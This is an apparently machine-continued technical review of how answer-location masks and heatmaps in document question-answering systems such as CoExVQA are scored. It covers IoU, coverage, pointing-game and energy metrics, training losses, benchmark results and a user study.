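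All the OCR methods depend on the answer being printed on the page. Giovannini and colleagues removed questions whose answers require reasoning or synthesis, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues limited their groundedness checks to answers that appear as a single stretch of text. Without such a restriction, matching can produce boxes around unrelated text. If the answer to "How many items are listed?" is "3", the third rule could match the date "13 March". If the answer to "Is there a late fee?" is "no", it could match "Invoice No. 4471".

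Errors can be harder to notice when the answer is a sum. If a question asks for the subtotal and tax combined, matching would put the box around the printed total, which is the same number. A model that added the two amounts would base its answer on good evidence, but a faithful mask would fall entirely outside the box.

Evidence annotations can handle such questions by marking several regions. *VisProve* (2026) labels each region as a quotation, a compression of stated information or the basis for an inference such as a calculation. In that scheme, the subtotal and tax lines would both support an inference. In *VELD-QA* (2026), people identified the supporting pages and elements for 15,000 questions about long documents, including charts and tables. VISTAQA averages 3.89 masks per sample for counting questions, and one sample in the benchmark has 57.

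Absent objects are the hardest to annotate. In 314 of VISTAQA's 1,157 samples, no valid evidence exists, and the correct mask is empty. This rule is sensible for catching models that invent objects, and a system that always predicts a box, as CoExVQA does, would get no credit for its mask on any of these samples. But a clerk confirming that an invoice has no late fee would have to read the whole page, so a mask covering the page would be just as defensible as an empty one.

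## How a mask is scored against an annotated region

A localisation score measures how well a mask matches an annotated region. Common scores can differ sharply for the same mask because some measure how much of the region the mask covers, some measure how much it covers outside the region, and one depends only on the mask's brightest point.

In the formulas below, B is the annotated region and M is the region a mask keeps after thresholding. |B| and |M| are their areas, M ∩ B is their overlap, and M ∪ B is everything either one covers. For a heatmap, hᵢ is the nonnegative value at patch or pixel i.

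### Regions with definite edges

Indrehus and colleagues compare the answer boxes that CoExVQA predicts with the annotated ones in three ways:

- coverage = |M ∩ B| / |B|
- area ratio = |M| / |B|
- IoU = |M ∩ B| / |M ∪ B|

Recall is another name for coverage, and precision is |M ∩ B| / |M|. The table gives all four scores for the invented invoice, where the annotated region is a box around the value "$180,000".

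| What the mask keeps | Coverage | Precision | Area ratio | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The whole total row | 1 | 0.083 | 12 | 0.083 |
| A box of the same size, shifted by half its width | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| The credit-limit figure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The dollar sign (about an eighth of the value box) | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| The whole page | 1 | 0.002 | 500 | 0.002 |

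Every score except IoU is perfect for at least one useless mask. A mask over the whole page has full coverage, a mask over only the dollar sign has full precision, and a mask over the credit-limit figure is exactly the right size.

IoU avoids these traps, but it rates the shifted box four times as high as the total row. If the shift is to the left, that box shows "$180" and cuts off the rest, so a reader would get the wrong sum. The row shows the label and the complete figure. Extra area costs so much here because the value is tiny. For a mask with coverage C and area ratio A,

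IoU = C / (1 + A − C),

so the IoU of any mask that contains the whole value is simply 1/A.

Using patches makes high scores even harder to reach. With 512 patches, the smallest set that contains the value has an IoU of at most 0.34, about the same as the score for the box that cuts the figure in half. Even the best possible patch mask would fail at a pass mark of 0.5, which Georgiou used for text regions.

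Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that a mask correctly places inside or outside the region, is even less suitable for small answers. An empty mask would score 99.8% on the invoice. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) also finds that pixel accuracy separates methods less clearly than IoU or F1 does on photographs. (F1 combines precision and recall. For a single mask it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks masks in the same order as IoU.)

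High coverage can be misleading. When Indrehus and colleagues trained CoExVQA without a penalty on box size, it reached a mean coverage of 0.87 on DocVQA, but its mean IoU was 0.02 and its mean area ratio was 334. Their preferred version had a coverage of only 0.37, with an IoU of 0.06 and an area ratio of 19.5, but it answered more questions correctly (34% compared with 27%).

Such averages can hide large differences between pages. Putting the preferred version's coverage and area ratio into the formula above gives an IoU of 0.018, less than a third of the reported mean, so some of its boxes must be much tighter than the averages suggest. Its mean coverage was 0.70 when the model answered correctly and 0.13 when it answered incorrectly. A few very short answers can also dominate the mean area ratio, so it would be useful to report the median too.

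Indrehus and colleagues argue that an area ratio above 1 isn't necessarily bad, because the extra area may contain sensible context. That is fair, but none of these scores measures whether it does. A mask scored against a box around the value gets the same score whether its extra area contains the label or a blank margin.

### Heatmaps

Two scores use the heatmap directly, without a threshold.

The pointing game counts a hit if the highest value in the heatmap lies inside the annotated region B. The score for a dataset is hits / (hits + misses).

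The energy-based pointing game measures how much of the heatmap's total weight lies inside B:

energy score = Σ_{i in B} hᵢ / Σᵢ hᵢ.

This measure has several names. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concerns faults in electrical signals, uses "relevance mass accuracy", and *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) uses "attribution localization".

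Suppose a heatmap of the invoice has 60% of its weight on the label "Total amount", 30% on the value and 10% outside the row, with its peak on the label. If the annotated region is the value box, the heatmap misses in the pointing game and has an energy score of 0.30. If the annotated region is the whole row, the same heatmap hits and has an energy score of 0.90.

Neither the hit nor the energy score requires the heatmap to cover the whole region. If all the weight were on the dollar sign, the heatmap would get a hit and an energy score of 1 against both the value and the row.

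Precision and recall at the top K% measure completeness. The evaluator takes the K% of the page with the highest heatmap values as the region M and applies the formulas from the previous section. Fixing the size stops a method from gaining recall by marking more of the page, but it also limits precision. With K = 30, no heatmap of the invoice can have a precision above 0.0067, because the annotated value covers only 0.2% of the page. Precision at a fixed K therefore depends heavily on how long the answers are.

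*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* removes this limit by keeping exactly as many points as the annotated region contains. Precision and recall are then equal, and IoU measures location instead of size. But the annotation sets the threshold, so the score describes a region that a user without the annotation would never see. According to the paper, both this score and the energy score are also trivially high when the annotated region fills most of the signal.

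Soft IoU compares the whole heatmap with the region without any threshold. Let bᵢ be 1 inside the annotated region and 0 outside it, and scale the heatmap to values between 0 and 1. Then

soft IoU = Σᵢ min(hᵢ, bᵢ) / Σᵢ max(hᵢ, bᵢ).

The score rewards high values throughout the region and low values everywhere else, but a faint mask can score the same as a misplaced one. A mask with the value 0.5 over exactly the right box scores 0.5, and so does a solid mask that covers the box and an equal area of blank paper beside it.

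Soft IoU and the energy score depend heavily on how researchers scale the heatmap. If a heatmap is 1 on the value and 0.1 everywhere else, the faint background adds up to about fifty times the weight of the value, and both scores are 0.02. Min–max scaling, a common step, sets the lowest point of the heatmap to 0 and the highest to 1, which raises both scores to 1. The pointing game result doesn't change, because rescaling doesn't move the peak.

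### The pointing game in photographs

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game to test whether a classifier's map could pick out one kind of object in a crowded photograph. The researchers chose a category present in the image, produced a map for it, and counted a hit if the map's peak fell on any annotated object of that category. They used two photograph collections, VOC07 and COCO, and averaged the accuracy over categories.

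They also expanded each annotated region by 15 pixels so that coarse maps would not be at a disadvantage to fine ones. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* still uses this margin. The margin makes little difference for a large object such as an elephant. But if the invoice measured 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the margin would more than triple the area of the value box and extend the box above and below the total row, so a peak on the edge of the tax line could count as a hit.

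Many photographs were too easy. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on VOC07, better than one of the methods tested, and 27.7% on COCO. The researchers therefore reported results on a harder subset, in which the objects cover less than a quarter of the image and another category is present. On this part of VOC07, pointing at the centre scored 42.6%, compared with 72.3% for their best method.

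That method was good at pointing to objects but bad at outlining them. It subtracts a map of the evidence against a category from a map of the evidence for it, which tends to leave only the most distinctive part of the object. When the researchers drew boxes from the maps and required an IoU of 0.5, the method failed on 57.0% of images. A version without the subtraction, which had been worse at pointing, failed on 38.7%.

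The original game tests maps only for categories that are in the picture, so it can't penalise a map that marks something just as strongly for an absent category. *Grad-CAM* describes a variant that also tests absent categories. It uses maps for the classifier's five most likely categories and rejects a category if its map's peak is below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent category counts as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, and the best method from the 2016 paper scored 60.30%.

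Crediting a method for rejecting absent categories gives it a new way to score without locating anything. In *Ablation Path Saliency*, Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) needed 310 maps to cover the annotated objects in 100 COCO images, about three per image. If the images in Grad-CAM's test were similar, about two of the five categories would be absent on average, and a method that rejected every category would score close to 40%. Hit rates for present and absent categories therefore need to be reported separately.

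A similar rule would suit VISTAQA's questions about absent objects. The annotated region for these questions is empty, so computing coverage or the area ratio would mean dividing by zero, as would computing IoU if the mask is correctly empty too.

The pointing game also gives full credit to a map that finds one of several target regions and misses the rest. White, Ngan and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, studied chest X-rays in which more than one region could be enough by itself for a classifier to detect fluid around the lungs. A hospital doctor annotated the images, and the researchers adapted the game to multiple targets. On this version, their method outperformed others such as Grad-CAM by an average of 27%.

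### Baseline maps

A mask's score is easier to interpret when compared with the scores of maps that ignore the question. Three such maps are useful for documents. A uniform map gives every part of the page the same weight, a centre-weighted map gives less weight towards the edges, and a text-only map spreads its weight evenly over the printed text.

To calculate their scores for the invoice, we assume that text covers 20% of the page and that the label and value are the only text in the total row. The value is centred 800 units across and 700 down, and the row runs from 250 to 850 units across. The centre-weighted map is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 units.

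| Map | Energy in the value | Energy in the row | Chance that the peak hits the value | Coverage of the value by the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ties broken at random | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.2% | 0.10 |
| Centre-weighted | 0.0016 | 0.042 | 0 | 0 |
| Text-only, ties broken at random | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.50 |
| The 60/30/10 heatmap | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |

The text-only map covers half of the value on average, five times as much as the uniform map. The energy scores are harder to reach by chance, and the 60/30/10 heatmap scores far above all three baselines even though its peak misses the value. The text-only map does slightly worse than the uniform map on the row because most of the row is blank.

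The centre-weighted map is a much weaker baseline on this invoice than on photographs, where an adjustment near the edges can change a map's score a lot. Heavy smoothing had pushed the peaks of Sagemüller and Verdier's maps towards the image border, so they suppressed the border afterwards. In a test on 100 VOC07 images, this raised one version's score from 52.4% to 76.4%. The adjustment corrected a real fault, but it would also have improved many maps that had nothing to do with the classifier.

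### Scores that disagree about methods

The choice of score can change which method looks best. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight image classifiers with the same 1,000 photographs. Its pointing game used the rectangle around each object, which covered 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61. Its energy score used the object's exact outline, and a random map scored 0.18.

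Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score of 1.00 on three of the classifiers, but its energy scores there were only 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55. On one of those three, a gradient method, VarGrad, had the same energy score as Grad-CAM but a pointing score of only 0.90. VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on energy on five of the eight classifiers. None of the six methods scored for energy exceeded 0.60 on any classifier.

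Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance came largely from the loose rectangles. That is plausible, but they changed both the score and the region. A map can peak on an object and still spread half its weight over the background, so some of the drop would remain even if the regions were the same. Also measuring the energy inside the rectangles would show how much each change contributed. They also took each map's absolute values and min–max scaled them before scoring, and scaling can greatly affect the energy score, as the invoice example shows.

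Even with the same score, model rankings can also change with the attribution method used to produce the maps. *CBM-Bench* (2026) compares models that first predict named concepts, such as the parts of a bird, and then use them to classify the image. It ranked six models by how much energy fell on the right part, using maps from three attribution methods. On one dataset, two of the methods ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94, while another pair gave partly reversed rankings, with a correlation of −0.37. Six models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the result suggests that an energy score depends on the attribution method as well as the model.

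*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) sensibly reports the pointing game, the energy score and IoU together. The annotated regions are boxes for photographs and pixel masks for BRISC, a set of brain scans. The paper also tests faithfulness separately by deleting or inserting parts of the image, and treats the two groups of tests as complementary.

### Scoring one mask against two regions

Scoring a learned mask against a second region can help determine what the mask marks, a question that more scores against the same box can't settle. The evaluator scores the mask against both the answer region and the evidence region, then interprets the results together. On the invoice, the answer region is the value and the evidence region is the total row.

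| What the mask keeps | Coverage of the value | Coverage of the row | Share of the mask inside the row | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | It locates the answer |
| The label and the value | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | It marks the evidence |
| The whole row | 1 | 1 | 1 | It marks the evidence |
| The label | 0 | 0.08 | 1 | It follows the wording of the question |
| A quarter of the page, including the row | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | It contains the evidence but doesn't single it out |
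| The credit-limit figure | 0 | 0 | 0 | It is in the wrong place, or the model used other evidence |

The diagnostic rule has three steps:

1. Compare the share of the mask inside the evidence region with that of a text-only mask of the same size. If the mask does no better, it is too unselective to interpret.
2. Check how much of the answer it covers.
3. Check how much of the evidence outside the answer it covers.

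A mask that passes the second check but not the third marks where the answer is. A mask that passes the third but not the second probably marks what resembles the question, and one that passes both marks the answer and its support.

How annotators draw the evidence region affects how much coverage rises when a mask improves. If they mark the whole row, which is mostly blank, adding the label to a mask that covers only the value raises coverage only from 0.08 to 0.17, although it makes the explanation much better for a reader. If they draw two tight boxes around the label and the value, the same change raises coverage from 0.5 to 1. Scoring each box separately is better still, because a long label then can't outweigh a short value.

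For a heatmap, the energy score directly shows how the weight is divided between regions. The 60/30/10 heatmap has 60% of its weight on the evidence outside the answer, 30% on the answer and 10% elsewhere. It marks the evidence as a whole but leans towards the wording of the question, as one would expect if a ColPali-type prior had dominated its training. If it were scored only against the value box, it would get 0.30 and look mostly wrong.

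### Misses that may be truthful

Sagemüller and Verdier object to the pointing game because its misses may be the most informative cases. A miss can show that a classifier relies on something unexpected, such as the background. *SVD-Fusion CAM* applies the same objection to localisation scores in general. If a classifier uses an object's surroundings, a faithful map will score lower for showing them.

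The 2016 paper that introduced the game contains a likely example. In one photograph, the map for "sink" fell on the faucet. The researchers listed this as a failure and explained that the two objects often appear together. But a classifier trained on such photographs could easily learn to recognise a sink by its faucet. If this one did, the map correctly marked the shortcut the classifier was using, even though it was scored as a miss.

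Sagemüller and Verdier reply that a useful method should still score about as well as existing ones. Grad-CAM hit the object in 90.5% of cases on their VOC07 images, which suggests that the classifier relies largely on the objects. The harder subset is stronger evidence, because Grad-CAM scored 80.4% there, while always choosing the centre of the image scored only 41.9%. If a new method missed much more often, the classifier's use of the background would not be enough to explain it.

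This reply works for averages, but it can't establish whether the mask in any particular miss correctly marks what the classifier used. The objection can also be used to excuse a weak method. Sagemüller and Verdier's method scored 84.3% on the same images and 64.8% on the harder ones, and they suggest that its extra misses might reflect greater sensitivity to odd behaviour in the classifier. That is possible, but a method that was simply less accurate would produce the same scores.

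The reply is weaker for documents, which have no comparable record of high localisation scores. But a system such as DocVXQA gives its final answer from the masked page, which leaves fewer ways to explain a miss without faulting the mask. If the mask hides every copy of "$180,000" and the system still gives that answer, it must have calculated the figure from other visible amounts, guessed it from patterns learned in training, or got it from information encoded in the mask. If the system answers with the subtotal and the mask marks the subtotal, the mask probably shows what the system used, even though it misses the annotated region. Evaluators should therefore report localisation scores separately for correct and incorrect answers, and check for other copies of the answer before counting a miss as a fault in the mask.

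## Predicting the relevant evidence and the answer location separately

DocVXQA uses a single mask to show both what is relevant to the question and where the answer is. CoExVQA, by Indrehus and colleagues, instead marks the evidence related to the question with a heatmap and the answer with a box. It then writes its answer using only the contents of the box.

### From the page to the heatmap, the box and the answer

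CoExVQA builds on the base version of Pix2Struct, fine-tuned on DocVQA, and adds 48 million parameters to the original 282 million. It processes a page in five steps:

1. The encoder turns the page, with the question printed above it, into a list of numbers for each patch.
2. A small network, the question projector, gives each patch a relevance score between 0 and 1. These scores form the heatmap.
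3. A gating module adjusts the numbers for each patch according to its score.
4. A second network, the answer projector, combines the adjusted patches with the question and predicts the centre, width and height of one box.
5. The system hides or crops away everything outside the box. Pix2Struct then processes the resulting image from scratch, with the same question, and writes the answer.

The gate in step 3 uses FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation). It replaces a patch's numbers E with E × (1 + γ) + β, where two small networks calculate γ and β from the patch's heatmap score. A score of 0 doesn't delete the patch, so the answer projector can still use parts of the page that the heatmap marks as irrelevant.

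The box is much stricter because the second pass receives only the pixels inside it. Text elsewhere on the page can affect the answer only by affecting the box.

Each output has its own training target:

| Output | Training target | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | A relevance prior for the page and question | ColSmol-500M, a retrieval model of the ColPali type |
| Box | A box around the printed answer | A search for the written answer in OCR text |
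| Answer | The written answer | The dataset |

The heatmap loss is the mean squared difference between the heatmap and the prior, as in DocVXQA, and the answer loss is cross-entropy. The weight of the answer loss rises from zero over the first 10 epochs, so that the model learns to place the box before it learns to read the answer from it.

### How the losses shape the box

Three losses train the box:

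- overlap loss = 1 − GIoU
- centre loss = the distance between the predicted and annotated centres, as a fraction of the page
- area loss = (√A − 1)², where A is the area ratio

Generalised IoU (GIoU) is the IoU minus the fraction of the smallest rectangle around both boxes that neither box covers. Two boxes that don't overlap always have an IoU of zero, but their GIoU falls as they move apart, so training can still bring them closer together.

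The overlap loss penalizes a box that is too large less than one that misses the answer. If the predicted box contains the whole annotated box, GIoU equals IoU and the loss stays below 1. If the boxes are apart, the loss is above 1. When the answer's location is uncertain, a huge box that certainly contains it is therefore safer than a small box that might miss it.

The area loss counteracts this. It is at most 1 for a box that is too small, but 456 for a box that covers the whole invented invoice. The next table adds up the three losses for that invoice, using the weights from three of Indrehus and colleagues' training runs. The annotated box surrounds the value "$180,000".

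| Predicted box | Crop run without area penalty | Preferred crop run | Best mask run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value exactly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole total row | 3.25 | 2.91 | 1.90 |
| A box of the right size, 100 units too low | 5.20 | 4.37 | 1.82 |
| The whole page | 3.72 | 12.34 | 47.17 |

Without an area penalty, boxing the whole page gives a lower loss than a near miss. This helps explain why the run without the penalty produced boxes with a mean coverage of 0.87 and a mean area ratio of 334. In the preferred crop run, an area weight of 0.02 gives the whole page the highest loss, while the total row still has a much lower loss than the near miss. In the mask run, the area weight is 0.1 and the near miss has a slightly lower loss than the row, even though only the row contains the answer.

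The run without the penalty had an ANLS of 0.40, close to the preferred run's 0.43. So the penalty matters less for the answers than for the explanation, because without it the box is hundreds of times larger than the answer and almost useless to a reader.

### Hiding the rest of the page or enlarging the box

Indrehus and colleagues tested two versions of the last step. The mask version hides everything outside the box and leaves the text at its original size. The crop version cuts out the box and enlarges it to fill the image.

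The difference between masking and cropping matters because Pix2Struct scales every image to fit a fixed number of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. With 512 patches, the square invoice shrinks to about 362 by 362 pixels, and the value is 7 pixels high. Masking doesn't change that height, but cropping increases it to about 40 pixels if the box contains the total row.

To find the ceiling for each variant, the researchers gave the model the annotated boxes instead of predicted ones. ANLS was 0.87 with cropping and 0.54 with masking. They also tried two methods that skip the second pass through the encoder and only limit which patches the decoder can use. These methods reached 0.33 and 0.38, and they restrict the model less because the encoder has already mixed information from the whole page into every patch. The second pass roughly doubles training and answering time.

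The ceiling of 0.87 is higher than the 0.77 that an ordinary Pix2Struct achieves on full pages. But with an annotated box, the model doesn't have to choose the right text, which is the hardest part of the task, so the ceiling measures only how well it reads that text.

### Results on two datasets

| System | Patches | DocVQA accuracy | DocVQA ANLS | PFL-DocVQA accuracy | PFL-DocVQA ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
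| Pix2Struct, unrestricted | 4,096 | not given | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| DocVXQA | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| CoExVQA, mask | 512 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| CoExVQA, crop | 512 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

On PFL-DocVQA, the crop variant beats DocVXQA by 12 points of ANLS with half as many patches. On DocVQA, it is 11 points behind.

The different patch budgets make it hard to tell how much the explanations reduce performance. CoExVQA has to find the answer on a page with an eighth of the patches the unrestricted model receives, although cropping then gives the text inside the box more patches than it had on the full page. Resolution may also explain why the run without an area penalty reached only 0.40 even though its boxes contained most of the answer region. The comparison lacks the obvious control, an unrestricted Pix2Struct with 512 patches.

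CoExVQA's DocVQA scores also seem slightly inflated. They come from 4,955 validation questions, exactly the number for which the OCR search found an answer box. Counting the other 7.4% of validation questions as wrong would lower its ANLS from 0.43 to 0.40. DocVXQA doesn't need answer boxes, so its scores probably include those questions.

The results on PFL-DocVQA are probably better because its documents or questions are easier for this kind of system. Indrehus and colleagues attribute the better results to the dataset's size, but their own tests with other models suggest otherwise. They trained a larger Pix2Struct, with 1.3 billion parameters, on a random fifth of PFL-DocVQA. The full dataset is about six times as large as DocVQA, so this fifth is only slightly larger than DocVQA. Accuracy was still 0.58, compared with 0.38 when the same model was trained on DocVQA.

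A larger model didn't solve the localisation problem either. On DocVQA, mean coverage was 0.39 with the larger Pix2Struct and 0.37 with the base version.

### Why better boxes can go with worse answers

The localisation scores for the two main variants were as follows:

| Variant and dataset | IoU | Coverage | Area ratio | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, DocVQA | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| Crop, DocVQA | 0.06 | 0.37 | 19.5 | 0.43 |
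| Mask, PFL-DocVQA | 0.43 | 0.69 | 2.9 | 0.63 |
| Crop, PFL-DocVQA | 0.47 | 0.76 | 4.9 | 0.78 |

On DocVQA, the variant with the better IoU gives much worse answers. Yet within the crop variant, better boxes go with better answers:

| Answer | Questions | IoU | Coverage | Area ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (ANLS of at least 0.75) | 1,968 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 12.9 |
| Partly correct (0.50 to 0.75) | 386 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 21.0 |
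| Incorrect (below 0.50) | 2,601 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 24.3 |

Both patterns can hold because the two comparisons vary different things. Within one model, the area penalty and the way the box is presented are the same for every question, so performance depends heavily on whether the box contains the answer. The variants differ in both. The mask variant leaves the text small, and its ANLS was only 0.54 even with the annotated boxes. Its heavier area penalty also produces tight boxes, which can cut into the text. The crop variant's boxes are looser but still cover less than 3% of the page on average, so cropping enlarges the text considerably.

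In one of the paper's examples, a version with a tight box (an area ratio of about 2.5) found the right figure for a publication expense but misread "10,596" as "10,646". Indrehus and colleagues suspect that tight boxes sometimes cut off part of a digit, so that a 7 looks like a 1.

Cropping isn't enough by itself. When the researchers trained the crop variant with the same loss weights as the best mask run, its ANLS was only 0.19. The best crop run for each area weight gives a clearer picture:

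| Area weight | Area ratio | Coverage | IoU | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.6 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 0.02 | 19.5 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 334 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The other loss weights also varied between these runs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the area penalty. But IoU hardly changes across the first four runs, while ANLS more than doubles. Coverage tracks ANLS more closely than IoU does until the boxes become huge. IoU penalises spare area, which does little harm when the model reads from an enlarged crop.

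Indrehus and colleagues treat the gap in coverage between correct and incorrect answers as evidence that the explanations are faithful. But a model that receives only the contents of a box will naturally do better when the answer is inside it. Answer length may also add to the gap, because a long answer is easier to hit and gives a lower area ratio.

Coverage is only 0.70 even when the answer is correct, which is more surprising. This is partly due to the labels. The researchers enlarged each annotated box, so even an exact fit to the printed answer doesn't count as full coverage. In other cases the label may be wrong, or the predicted box may contain another copy of the answer. The model can also read incomplete text. In one example, the box cut off the top of a signature and the model still answered "Chris".

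Some correct answers could be guesses, because the model can produce a plausible answer without any visible evidence. When asked for the total bill, which was 262.05, it chose a region with no readable text and answered "$1,000.00".

### What people recovered from the explanations

In the user study, 17 participants each saw 12 examples. Six included the model's answer, and participants judged whether it was right. They accepted 88% of the correct answers and 9% of the incorrect ones. For the other six, participants saw the page with the heatmap and box and worked out the answer themselves. They succeeded in 88% of trials when the model had been correct (about 60 of 68) and 15% when it had been incorrect (about 5 of 34).

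All 34 of those incorrect trials came from two examples, so the 15% depends heavily on which two the researchers chose. If the model had boxed the right figure but misread it in one of them, as it did with "10,596", most participants could have recovered the correct answer, and the rate would have risen to around half.

The study also had no comparison group that used DocVXQA's masks or the page alone. Participants saw the heatmap and box together, so the recovery rates can't separate their effects, but the ratings suggest the box was more useful. For correct predictions, participants gave the box an average of 6.2 out of 7 for quality and the heatmap 4.4 for relevance. They were slightly more likely to disagree than agree that the heatmap matched where they would look.

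Participants' ratings of faithfulness are weak evidence, because they had already been told in the instructions that the model answers only from inside the box. The explanations could also give false reassurance, since participants considered the explanation sufficient in 29% of judgements about incorrect answers.

Eleven participants preferred to see the answer location outlined on the full page, and five preferred to have everything else hidden. Those who chose the outline mentioned that it obscured less of the page.

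### What the separate outputs settle

The model is trained to place the box around the printed answer, and the final pass receives only what is inside it. A reader can therefore use the box's position to tell whether an error came from failing to locate the answer or from misreading it.

The heatmap's meaning is less clear because it comes from the prior, which mostly follows the wording of the question. Although the heatmap is called evidence, it may not be the reason the model chose its box.

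Imitating the prior also does little to help the model find answers. In a test by Indrehus and colleagues without the answer loss, raising the prior's weight from 0 to 1 increased mean coverage from 0.144 to 0.156 with the FiLM gate but lowered it from 0.141 to 0.123 with a simpler gate. Masking parts of the heatmap lowers accuracy, so the answer projector does make some use of it, but the projector also receives the question directly and can use patches that the heatmap marks as irrelevant.

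The choice of box therefore remains unexplained. Suppose CoExVQA draws a box around the total on the invoice rather than the same figure on the credit-limit line. It may have used the label "Total amount", or it may have learned that totals are usually near the bottom right. Either rule would produce the same box. The heatmap could mark the label in both cases, because its training rewards similarity to the prior whether or not the label influenced the box.

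### Other systems that output answer boxes

Vision-language models can also give a box when asked, but the box is often poor even when the answer is correct. In *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs*, the boxes from three models had a mean IoU of 0.01 to 0.05 on BoundingDocs. DocExplainerV0, a separate network trained to locate answers that another model had given, raised the mean to between 0.18 and 0.19. Searching the OCR text for the answer gave 0.41 to 0.49, though the search had an advantage because the dataset's own boxes came from OCR matching.

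*ExStrucTiny* (2026), a benchmark for extracting information from documents, also found that correct text did not reliably come with a correct location. The best IoU it reported was 14.4%. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap can be even larger. On BBox-DocVQA, GPT-5.2 answered 92% of questions correctly but scored 2.2 out of 100 for localisation, while Gemini 3 Flash answered 80% correctly and scored 60.2.

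Training on boxes improves localization considerably. De Grandis and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on their labels and raised its box F1 on DocVQA questions from 14.6 to 75.3, counting a box as correct if its IoU was above 0.5. However, text accuracy fell from 67.7% to 61.9%. Their boxes surround whole layout elements, which are much easier to locate than a single number.

Lu and colleagues also trained their own model, PreciseDoc-Reasoner, with a reward for accurate boxes and a penalty for surplus ones. Without the penalty, the model produced many nearly identical boxes. Its score rose from 51.2 to 72.0 on BBox-DocVQA, which measures only recall, but fell from 46.4 to 10.5 on the TRIG benchmark, which also penalises surplus area. CoExVQA's area penalty prevents a similar shortcut, in which the model predicts one enormous box instead of many small ones.

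Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and colleagues (2025) achieved the highest localisation score on DocVQA in *DocVAL*. They trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on step-by-step reasoning written by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A rule-based program removed poor examples and later gave the smaller model corrections to its boxes. They compared the result with *ARIAL* (Mohammadshirazi, 2025), a system that reads the page with OCR, generates an answer and then matches it to a region of text.

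| System | Parameters of the main model | DocVQA ANLS | DocVQA localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoExVQA, crop | 0.33 billion | 0.43 | Mean IoU 0.06 |
| ARIAL | 27 billion | 0.89 | mAP 50.1 |
| DocVAL | 12 billion | 0.91 | mAP 82.4 |

Mean average precision (mAP) here averages results over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. If mAP is roughly the average share of boxes that pass each threshold, DocVAL's mean IoU must be at least 0.78. That is far above CoExVQA's mean IoU, but DocVAL's model is also about 36 times as large, so we can't tell from this comparison whether separating the heatmap from the box is a good design.

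DocVAL's score warrants some caution. Guha Neogi and colleagues took their test questions from the pool that had passed their own filter, which removed 7.3% of the examples. Even if the model had failed on all of those, its mAP would still be about 76, so the filter can't explain its lead over ARIAL. An arithmetic error is more worrying. The paper reports an IoU of 0.98 for one example, but the published coordinates give 0.91. The error may be only in the text, but the same mistake in the evaluation code would inflate the mAP.

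DocVAL's box also doesn't limit which text the model can use to answer, whereas CoExVQA's does. DocVAL has the whole page available and outputs its reasoning, then the answer, then the box. In one example, it gave a three-line address correctly but boxed only the first line. CoExVQA could not have read the other two lines from that box. A reader can check DocVAL's box against the page, but would need a separate test to find out whether the answer came from the marked text.

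## Testing whether the marked region produced the answer

A mask can match the annotated region perfectly even if the model took its answer from somewhere else, because the annotation marks only where the answer is. To find out what the model relied on, an experimenter has to change the image and see whether the answer changes.

### Hits, misses and actual use

A mask may or may not overlap the annotated region, and in either case the model may or may not have used what the mask marks. The invented invoice can illustrate all four combinations. Its annotated region is the total, but the crude model copies the largest sum, which is on the credit-limit line.

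| | The model used the marked text | The model did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| The mask hits the annotation | A careful model reads the total, and the mask marks the total | The crude model copies the credit limit, and the mask marks the total |
| The mask misses the annotation | The crude model copies the credit limit, and the mask marks the credit limit | The crude model copies the credit limit, and the mask marks the supplier's logo |

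Both cells in a row have the same localisation score. The top right cell is the most dangerous for a clerk because nothing looks wrong.

CoExVQA has drawn boxes that missed the annotated region but showed where its answer came from, and boxes that did neither. In one example from Indrehus and colleagues, the correct answer was "PHILIP MORRIS U.S.A.", but the model boxed a different heading and answered "Virginia Slims Superslims Consumer Testi". The box missed the annotation but showed the source of the model's answer. In another case, the model answered "$1,000.00" after boxing an area with no readable text. That box also missed the annotation, and the figure can't have come from it.

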